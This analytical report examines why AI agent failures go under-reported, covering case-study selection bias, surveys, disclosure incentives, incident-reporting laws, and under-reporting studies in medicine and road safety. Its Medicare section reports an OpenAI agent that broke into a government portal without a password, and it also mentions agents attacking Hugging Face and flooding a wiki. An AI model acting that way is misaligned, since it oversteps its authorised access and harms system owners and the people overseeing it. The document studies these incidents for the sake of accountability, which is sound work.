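Case studies supply details that surveys lack, such as what an agent does day to day, who checks its work and what it replaced. But a project has to pass through several stages before anyone publishes an account of it, and weak projects are more likely to drop out at each stage.

### How a project becomes a case study

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 insurers each start a project with the same vendor's claims agent. In 20 reliable projects, the agent fails on 2% of claims. In the other 80, where policies are harder to read and records are messier, it fails on 15%. The average failure rate across all 100 projects is 12.4%.

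Most insurers would begin with a pilot. An insurer that finds mistakes in 15% of the pilot's claims may end the project, and the vendor then has no customer from it to write a case study about.

If the agent goes into use, the vendor needs the insurer's permission to publish a case study. An insurer that is still correcting underpaid claims has good reason to refuse. Some satisfied customers will refuse too, perhaps because they do not want competitors to copy them.

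The vendor then chooses among the customers who agreed, and will naturally prefer those with the best results. An academic author has nothing to sell, but still needs a working system and a team with time to discuss it.

Finally, lawyers review the text. They may block the whole case study, or cut only the paragraph about underpaid claims, which leaves the project in the public record without its failures.

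| Stage | Reliable projects left | Unreliable projects left | Average failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Started | 20 | 80 | 12.4% |
| Survived the pilot | 20 | 40 | 10.7% |
| Customer agreed | 15 | 10 | 7.2% |
| Vendor selected it | 12 | 3 | 4.6% |
| Lawyers cleared it | 10 | 2 | 4.2% |

The 12 published projects have an average failure rate of 4.2%, about a third of the true rate of 12.4%. This gap remains even if every case study is accurate, and adding more case studies selected in the same way would not narrow it.

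Researchers also use published accounts as data. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) analyses 234 public conference talks to identify what works and what fails in practice. Speakers can be frank about their difficulties, but a company that has abandoned its agent is less likely to send someone to talk about it.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) scores 35 publicly described business deployments on how mature their controls are, using case studies, engineering blogs, talks and job advertisements. It counts missing evidence as a missing capability, and 28 of the 35 deployments received identical scores. The deployments may be that similar, or companies may leave the same things out of their public descriptions.

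### Agents that reached production

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned engineers directly and kept their employers anonymous, which avoided some of these problems. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with agents in pilots. They also received 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 from people whose systems were in production or pilots.

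| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Number of systems behind it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Rely on people to check outputs | 74% | 31 |
| Mainly serve the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 |
| Use an off-the-shelf model without further training | 70% | 20 |
| Follow a predefined workflow | 80% | 20 |

The study covered work that seldom appears in incident catalogues or on GitHub. Finance and banking accounted for 44% of the 69 deployed agents whose field was known, and one interviewed team ran an agent for insurance claims. That team learned of mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

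The sample leans towards projects that were going well. The researchers began with teams they knew at large technology companies and found others through contacts and events about agents. They distributed the survey at a summit, a meetup and an online course, and through social media. Engineers whose agent projects had already ended had less reason to attend the summit. Respondents who had worked on several systems could also choose to describe the one closest to production, although most had worked on only one.

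Pan and colleagues acknowledge this participation bias and warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Some of the samples are also small. Even if the 31 systems behind the 74% figure were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

The study does not measure how often agents fail. To conclude from it that simple, closely supervised agents succeed, we would also need to know how many abandoned agents were simple and closely supervised. Suppose 100 agents reached production, 68 of them with a limit of 10 steps, while companies abandoned another 400. The table shows two possibilities for those 400.

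| | If 272 abandoned agents had the limit | If 100 abandoned agents had the limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents with the limit that reached production | 68 of 340 (20%) | 68 of 168 (40%) |
| Agents without it that reached production | 32 of 160 (20%) | 32 of 332 (10%) |

The limit makes no difference in one case, while in the other, projects with it are four times as likely to reach production. In both cases, a study of the 100 projects that reached production would find that 68% had the limit.

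Pan and colleagues have some evidence for the second possibility. Their interviewees said they restricted agents to keep them reliable. Agents in the full survey, which includes prototypes and retired systems, also took more steps on their own than the deployed ones did. But a prototype may have looser limits simply because no customer depends on it yet. The interview guide included a question about why a team had abandoned its system, but all 20 systems covered by the interviews were live.

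Comparing failure rates among agents that reached production could be even more misleading. A bank might let an agent take 50 steps unsupervised only after the agent had proved exceptionally reliable. The most autonomous agents could then have the lowest failure rates, even if giving a typical agent the same autonomy would make it fail more often.

### Forecasts and the 95% claim

The best-known figures on abandoned agent projects are forecasts. The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) predicted that businesses would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner also cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but they reported how much their organisations had invested in agents, not how many projects they had cancelled.

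In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents in production. This forecast is easy to confuse with the other one, but it is a share of companies rather than projects.

Another widely repeated figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. News coverage used it to claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. The report itself states that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, that 5% of integrated pilots were producing millions of dollars in value, and that 5% of custom business tools reached production. These figures are not interchangeable because they are shares of organisations, pilots and tools, respectively.

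Accounts of the sample also differ. Fortune (2025), which helped spread the claim, described 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and an analysis of 300 public deployments. A critique by Sanders lists 52 interviews, 150 survey responses from people recruited at four conferences, and 300 implementations drawn from public announcements. If the implementations came from announcements, the report's evidence of widespread failure comes partly from projects that companies had chosen to publicise.

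Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) traces the 95% failure rate to a chart of task-specific tools that gives no sample sizes. BigDATAwire objects that the report counted pilots as failures if they brought some benefit but no sustained gain in profit. It also cites the report's finding that 67% of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33% of those built in-house. Any mix of the two groups would have a deployment rate of at least 33%, so the 5% success rate must describe a different group of projects or use a different definition of success.

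Even a reliable estimate of how many projects are cancelled or unprofitable would not show how often agents fail. A company may cancel an accurate agent because it costs too much, or keep one that gets 15% of claims wrong because correcting the errors is cheaper than processing every claim by hand.

### Why spectacular failures do not restore the balance

Some failed projects become public because they failed badly. They do not offset the success stories, since the failures that attract attention differ from the ones that end projects without publicity.

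*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) compared two sources on abandoned AI systems of all kinds, not only agents. It found 91 abandoned systems among the 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a public catalogue of AI incidents and controversies. In a survey, 28 practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned.

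In the repository, 85% of the abandoned systems had already been deployed. The survey lists only one of its 12 as abandoned at the deployment stage, and several never got beyond defining the problem or collecting data. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance, contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases but only three of the 17 in the survey. Fourteen of those 17 involved development problems such as poor data or inadequate performance.

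The survey is small and recruited volunteers through professional networks, so its percentages are rough, but the contrast is large. The obvious reason is that journalists and campaigners can object to a system people are using, but seldom hear about one that a team dropped because it could not get enough data. Chappidi and Singh note that organisations document abandoned projects less formally, and that practitioners were more inclined to describe projects that had continued, even in an anonymous survey.

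In the insurance example, suppose one of the 78 unpublished unreliable projects makes the news because its agent wrongly cancels thousands of policies. Adding it to the 12 case studies raises the average failure rate from 4.2% to 5%. Journalists would have to report on 38 of the 78 to raise the average to 12.4%.

Even then, the combined record would be misleading about what usually goes wrong. It would contain success stories and disasters, but hardly any projects that an insurer dropped because staff were tired of correcting deductibles. A firm that used this record to plan its own project might guard against mass cancellations but set aside too little time for checking ordinary claims.

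### Registering projects before the outcome

The remedy is to list projects before anyone knows how they will turn out, and then follow all of them. For the claims agent, each insurer would register its project before the pilot, stating the agent's purpose, the method for counting failures and the date for reporting them. If only 12 of the 100 insurers later published results, readers would at least know that 88 were missing, and researchers would know which insurers to ask.

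*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires US federal agencies to compile a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The inventory includes systems still in development or on trial, and an agency that drops a listed system must report it as retired the following year. Agencies may not reuse a retired system's identifier or withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment.

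The Department of Veterans Affairs shows what such a list can reveal. According to MeriTalk, it reported 367 uses of AI in 2025:

| Status | Uses of AI |
|---|---:|
| In development or being acquired | 136 |
| Pilot | 21 |
| Deployed | 138 |
| Retired | 72 |

A researcher who studied only the deployed systems would miss all 72 retired ones. Under OMB's definition, a retired system must have appeared in the previous year's inventory. That inventory had 229 entries, so the department dropped about 31% of its listed projects within a year. This is a better measure of how many projects ended than the retired systems' 20% share of the 2025 list.

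FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses across government, roughly 9% of them retired. Because the list had grown by nearly 70%, the retired uses equal about 15% of the previous year's entries. Veterans Affairs may abandon projects twice as often as the government as a whole, or it may be more careful about reporting the ones it abandons.

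The inventory has gaps that a register of agents would need to close. A project that an agency starts and drops between two yearly inventories never appears. FedScoop found that some agencies do not maintain the identifiers needed to follow a project from year to year, and OMB lets agencies remove those identifiers from the public version. Agencies can also report many common uses, such as writing code, booking travel and managing help-desk tickets, as a group, and agents can do all three. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

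Changes in coverage also make trends unreliable. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because it began reporting research projects it had left out. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, up from 21 in 2023.

The inventory has no field for how many tasks a system got wrong or why an agency retired it. That information has to come from records that teams keep while the project is running. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a four-month development pilot with 18 engineers that kept such records. The pilot logged 14 configuration changes and 23 alerts that the agent's performance might have worsened, eight of which proved genuine. One pilot cannot show how often companies abandon agents, but a log like this would be useful if the company later cancelled the project.

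A complete register would also have to report how much work each agent did. If every insurer with an unreliable agent stopped after 1,000 claims, while each reliable agent went on to process 100,000, the average failure rate across projects would still be 12.4%. But only 2.5% of all claims would have gone wrong, because the reliable agents handled nearly all of them. The 12.4% is the right figure for an insurer deciding whether to start a project, the 2.5% is right for estimating the total number of mishandled claims, and the 4.2% from the case studies is wrong for both purposes.

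## Why firms keep agent failures to themselves

A company that knows its agent has failed can usually decide whether to tell anyone. Outsiders cannot count failures they never hear about, so it is hard to measure how often companies stay silent. But researchers can check whether companies told investors about failures that the press had already reported.

### Public incidents in securities filings

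In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 US-listed companies. The incidents involved AI of all kinds, not only agents. They looked for each incident in the company's annual and quarterly reports over the following 12 months, along with its 8-Ks, the forms that announce major events as they happen.

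| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without a specific description | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

A carmaker using general language might warn that driver-assistance software can cause accidents without mentioning the crash its own software caused. The language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The study did not check whether companies had added the language because of the incident.

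Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows had large financial effects or had led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving unit. None of the seven was among the 57 incidents that the researchers classed as generative AI errors.

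All 307 incidents were already public, so companies did not keep them secret by omitting them from securities filings. Under securities law, an event is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and many of these incidents probably did not meet that standard. The researchers rated the harm as limited in 215 cases. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307, and for a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, a $10 million loss from a faulty agent would equal only 0.01% of revenue. Some companies may also have discussed an incident in a press release or on an earnings call, which the study did not cover.

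The search seems to have missed few disclosures. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had placed in the last two rows and found no disclosures they had missed. Only 20 of those 40 came from the group of 278, so the miss rate in that group could be up to about 14%. Even at that rate, companies would have disclosed only about 15% of all the incidents.

The 1.3% figure shows that investors' documents are a poor place to look for individual failures, even well-known ones, but it is not the probability that an agent failure gets reported. The study excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, and it could not include failures that never reached the press. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the 8-K, as the US securities regulator did in 2023 for material cyber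 incidents, which companies must report within four days. If the new rule kept the materiality test, an agent's refund of $120 for a $60 lamp would still go unreported.

### What a firm risks by disclosing

Suppose an insurer discovers that its claims agent has been applying last year's deductible and underpaying policyholders by $180 each. If the insurer published an account of the error, those policyholders would learn that they have a legal claim, and their lawyers could use the account as evidence. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) similarly links the growing discussion of AI in annual reports to litigation.

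Firms that keep failures to themselves also take a legal risk. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Texas sued nine days later and also alleged that the company had failed to disclose risks. These cases are about a chatbot, and the courts have not decided them. If the states win, staying silent will be riskier for firms that advertise an agent as safe while knowing of serious failures.

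The evidence on reputation comes from research on corporate disclosure in general. Chincholikar and Chawla cite studies in which managers withheld or delayed bad news, and theories in which firms stay silent to protect their reputation or to avoid giving competitors useful information. They also cite evidence that companies under-report cyberattacks. The insurer's rivals may have the same problem, but if only the insurer publishes, customers may conclude that it has the worst agent.

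Contracts can prevent a firm from disclosing a failure even when it is willing to. An insurer, for example, may have promised its vendor not to publish how the software performs, and the vendor may have promised not to discuss its customers. If a policyholder sues and settles, the settlement may require both sides to keep quiet. It is hard to say how common such terms are in contracts for agents, since those contracts are usually private.

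Security is a better reason for silence, at least temporarily. If an agent has broken into a system through an unknown weakness, publishing the details would help attackers until somebody fixes it. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI first reports a weakness in another organisation's software privately, and publishes only if the vendor agrees, attackers are already using the weakness, or publication is necessary to protect OpenAI, its customers or the public. Waiting for repairs may explain some of the delays in Manifold's ledger, but not an insurer's silence about a deductible.

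Liability insurance may encourage firms to report failures privately. Policies commonly require a firm to tell its insurer promptly about anything that could lead to a claim, and forbid it to admit fault without the insurer's consent. A retailer whose agent gave customers harmful advice might therefore tell its insurer and nobody else. It might also worry about its premium. These general features of liability insurance are a plausible motive for secrecy, but they don't show how many agent failures firms conceal because of it.

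Investigating costs money, and a firm that doesn't investigate has nothing to disclose. Suppose an insurer's AI agent handled 50,000 claims last year and underpaid 3% of them by $180 each, for a total of $270,000. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to recheck a claim and costs $40 an hour, rechecking them all would cost $500,000. The insurer would spend almost twice as much as the errors were worth, and would then owe policyholders the $270,000.

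Model developers face much larger bills. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for unintended actions by its agents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. Few deployers could afford a similar search, and many do not keep the records it would require.

### Reasons to disclose anyway

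One reason to disclose agent failures is that they may come out anyway. In September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had filled a German wiki with their own posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. The company then had to explain its silence as well as the agents' behaviour. OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

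On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary one would be enough. Two months later, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

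Fear of exposure is also most likely to make firms disclose the failures that the public would probably have heard about anyway. If disclosing a failure costs a firm $1 million in lost business and being caught hiding it costs $5 million, silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. The chance is probably higher than that for a deleted customer database, because the customers will notice, but almost certainly lower for an underpaid claim.

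A firm may also want to warn others. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. But a private email is enough to warn an affected organisation, so such warnings may never appear in a public catalogue. A public account would help other firms with the same weakness, but the drawbacks would fall on the firm that published it.

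A firm that describes many incidents, as Anthropic does in its system cards, can look worse than one that publishes less, because customers can't easily tell an honest firm from an unreliable one. Openness may still earn trust in the long run. A legal duty to report that applied to every firm would remove some of the disadvantage of disclosing more than competitors do. That may be one reason OpenAI told Australia's parliament that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

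### The Medicare portal

OpenAI gave that evidence because one of its agents had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking for information about public medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to make the Medicare server run its instructions without a password. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says the agent viewed non-public aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

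The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the agent ran on an unreleased model during an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer in its record of the case, incident 1707. An analyst who sorted the database by deployer would therefore count this laboratory test alongside agents at work in ordinary businesses.

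Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are Australian, so the breach falls a day later than in American accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
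| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

OpenAI held back what it knew for at least 29 days. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. The email then went to a public tip-off address and went unread for almost 36 hours.

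More than half of the 97 days may have passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. Services Australia had not noticed it either, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have noticed without the email. OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, had prompted a review of billions of test and training runs.

Other firms will have noticed the consequences of disclosure. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the breach was a crime, although the prime minister described its effect on privacy as minor. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian, a government review later recommended considering a new criminal offence for failing to prevent harm.

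Unusual circumstances helped the case become public. The agent had entered a government's system, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny, had kept records of the runs and had the resources to search them. Often none of these conditions holds when an insurer's agent underpays a claim.

### What the law obtains

Several laws now require companies to report some AI incidents to officials. The main ones are two articles of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

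| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | Normally 15 days, less for the gravest cases | Authorities in the country where it happened |
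| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's narrower definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

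Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Article 73 will have little effect for some time, because it depends on rules for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

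Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that New York's law covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the strictest duties for those earning over $500 million a year. In New York, as in California, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027 and also requires independent audits. US agencies published ten practices for AI incidents in October 2026, but these are voluntary and cover only training and evaluation.

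The public will see little of what companies report. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. California exempts the reports from its public-records law but must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. In New York, developers will file reports through a secure portal. In both states, members of the public can also report suspected incidents, but only if they learn of them.

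It was unclear whether even the best-known agent incident of 2026, the Hugging Face breach, met these definitions. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials considered the breach below the state's threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for two categories, security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web points out that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into either.

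Ordinary business failures are much further from the thresholds. The lamp refund and the underpaid claim fall outside all four provisions, and the deletion of a company's live database on Replit probably does too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require reports from a bank or retailer that only uses someone else's model. Matias and Zhang, responding to New York's rules, call for independent incident reporting on open models and agents too. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

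Article 73 of the EU AI Act will cover the most everyday business uses. Once the rules apply, if a hiring agent unlawfully rejected women, its provider would have to report this, and an employer that discovered the problem would have to inform the provider and the authorities. But if a hospital agent left an allergy out of a patient's records and a nurse spotted the omission in time, the provider would not have to report it, because no harm followed.

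These deadlines also start only when a company knows, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. If the Medicare breach had qualified, and OpenAI had learned of it on 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, 26 days before the email, and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. Neither law would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

### Compulsory or confidential

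Compulsory reporting covers firms that would otherwise say nothing, and it protects honest firms from being the only ones to publish bad news. But to be enforceable, it needs a definition of a reportable failure that a court can apply, which tends to mean death, injury or large losses. It may also give firms a reason to investigate less or to read the definition narrowly. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue.

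A confidential voluntary scheme, like the one aviation has run for decades, can accept near misses and small errors that no statute would cover. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a US database through which companies could report AI incidents and alert the government to new threats. If such a scheme kept the insurer's name private and promised not to punish it, the insurer could explain exactly how its agent came to use the wrong deductible. But the insurer would still have to spend staff time on a report that mainly helped its competitors, and the firms with the worst agents might never take part.

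The two approaches suit different failures, so a government could sensibly use both, but even together they would not produce a failure rate. Suppose insurers' agents complete a million runs a year, and 10,000 fail, 20 of them seriously. Insurers report 18 of the 20 because the law requires it. They also report 300 other failures to a voluntary scheme in its first year and 600 in its second, as more insurers hear about it.

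| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Compulsory reports | 18 | 18 |
| Voluntary reports | 300 | 600 |
| All reports | 318 | 618 |
| Reports per run | 0.03% | 0.06% |

The true failure rate is 1% in both years, but the number of reports nearly doubles. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields where incentives and confidential channels had this kind of effect on recorded rates.

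A regulator could require insurers to report their agent runs as well as their agent failures, and would then know how many runs the failures came from. It would still not know the probability that a failure is reported, because these reports, like surveys, miss any failure that nobody at the insurer has noticed.

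## Measured under-reporting in medicine, aviation and road safety

Researchers can measure how likely a failure is to be reported by searching ordinary records for failures and checking how many had already been reported. Researchers in medicine and road safety have done such validation studies for decades, but deployed agents still lack one. In aviation, a confidential reporting system has run since 1976, and researchers have also tried to measure the rates that cannot be calculated from its reports.

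### Hospital records

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events in the same 795 patients, a random sample of adults who had stayed more than 24 hours in one of three US hospitals in October 2004. An adverse event was a physical injury that medical care caused or contributed to.

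The first method was each hospital's voluntary reporting system. The second was a set of automated indicators that screen the diagnosis codes hospitals enter at discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, a structured chart review. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look for "triggers" such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote. When they find one, they read further to decide whether the patient was harmed, and a physician checks their conclusions.

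| Method | Adverse events found | Share of all 393 | Found among the 33 most severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chart review | 354 | 90% | 26 |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 9% | 5 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% | 2 |

The "ten times" in the title compares chart review with the other two methods, which together found a tenth of the events. Voluntary reports alone found about one in 100. That figure rests on only four reports, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3% to 2.6%. Even at the top of that range, relying on voluntary reports would mislead a hospital manager. They imply 0.5 adverse events per 100 admissions, while the three methods combined found 49.

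The three counts add up to exactly 393, so the table shows no event found by more than one method. If the researchers credited each event to only one method, voluntary reporting may have found more than 1% of the events. A separate check at one of the hospitals suggests that the difference would be small. A physician-led team there read everything the hospital held on the sampled patients, including financial records and wider health histories. Chart review had identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered at least one adverse event, the automated indicators 5.8% and voluntary reports none. A broader automated screen identified 46.6%, but it also flagged about 10% of the patients who had suffered no adverse event.

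Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Classen and colleagues counted injuries whether or not anyone could have prevented them, and a nurse may not consider an infection after surgery reportable. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since all were affiliated with the institute that developed the trigger tool and partly funded the study. However, other evaluations also found under-reporting. A 2018 review, *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, cites research that put the share captured by voluntary reporting at 2% to 8%.

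Chart review misses events too, because staff do not write everything down. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (2025) calls record review the widely accepted "gold standard", but notes that one method may miss an event that another finds. The count of 393 events is therefore probably too low.

### Drug reactions

Doctors in many countries can report suspected drug reactions to a national or regional scheme. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared these reports with the reactions found by more intensive data collection. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. The studies used different methods, in hospitals and in general practice, so the median does not apply to any particular drug or country.

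Reporting of adverse drug reactions also varies widely by type. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions*, compared UK hospital statistics for 1996 to 2000 with reports to the Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected reactions. For 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases, and for fatal reactions from 7% to 168%.

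The figure can reach 130% because the researchers compared totals without matching individual patients, and hospital statistics also miss drug reactions. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of a reaction and the scheme receives 100 reports, but only 30 patients appear in both. The ratio is 100%, although the scheme received reports on only 30 of the hospital's 100 patients. A validation study has to match individual cases to avoid this error.

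### Road crashes

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates what crashes cost the country, including crashes that never enter police records. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives these figures for 2019. The first row is a count of vehicles, and the other rows are counts of people.

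| Outcome | In police reports | Not in police reports | Share missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Damage only | 7,773,120 | 11,515,019 | 59.7% |
| Minor injury | 2,561,954 | 1,313,311 | 33.9% |
| Moderate injury | 310,848 | 116,271 | 27.2% |
| Serious injury | 132,222 | 8,945 | 6.3% |
| Severe or critical injury | 26,472 | 0 | 0% |
| Death | 36,500 | 0 | 0% |

The estimates of unreported crashes began with a survey in late 2009 and early 2010. A contractor interviewed about 2,300 households that had been in a crash in the previous 12 months and asked whether they had told the police. According to NHTSA, 697 of the 2,299 crashes had not been reported, or about 30% after weighting.

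Blincoe and colleagues put the share missing from police records much higher, at 53% of all crashes. One reason is that insurance records, which the researchers considered more accurate, showed more damaged vehicles than the survey or police data. Another is that police do not always file a report when they are told about a crash. States set minimum amounts of damage for reports, from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, so an officer may not file one for a minor collision. The researchers also multiplied the rates for unreported injuries by 1.51, because the original estimates had left out injured people other than the person interviewed.

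The estimate that no deaths go unreported is reliable because NHTSA keeps a census of fatal crashes. The same estimate for severe injuries is less certain because most crashes in the survey caused only property damage, so it could easily have missed a rare severe injury that was never reported to police.

Because more severe crashes are more likely to be reported, a single multiplier cannot correct the counts at every level of severity. Overall, there were about 2.14 crashes for every one in police reports. Multiplying the 33,621 fatal crashes by this ratio would give about 72,000, more than double the true number. Multiplying the damage-only crashes in police reports by the same ratio would give about 9.4 million, well below the estimated 10.9 million.

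Reports also over-represent severe cases. Fatal crashes make up 0.51% of police-reported crashes but only 0.24% of all crashes, so an analyst relying on police reports would think crashes were about twice as likely to be fatal as they are. A catalogue of agent failures could exaggerate their average severity in the same way.

In the hospitals, severity did much less to increase reporting. Voluntary reports covered none of the 22 events in the two most severe grades, including eight deaths. A plausible explanation is that a severe crash brings the police whether or not the driver wants them, while a severe injury in hospital can look like part of the patient's illness. Agent failures can also be costly without looking alarming. If an insurer's agent underpaid 10,000 claims by $180 each, policyholders would lose $1.8 million, but each payment would look ordinary. An estimate of how often agent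 failures are reported would therefore need to separate them by visibility as well as severity.

### Aviation

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can voluntarily report incidents and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and can penalise the people who report, so it asked NASA, which has no such power, to run the system.

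People who report aviation safety problems have unusually strong protections. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not use a report in enforcement action against anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it will not fine the person responsible or suspend their certificate, as long as they sent NASA a report within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and they had committed no other in the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and the waiver of penalties also excludes violations that show a lack of competence. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, then removes other identifying details and destroys the original.

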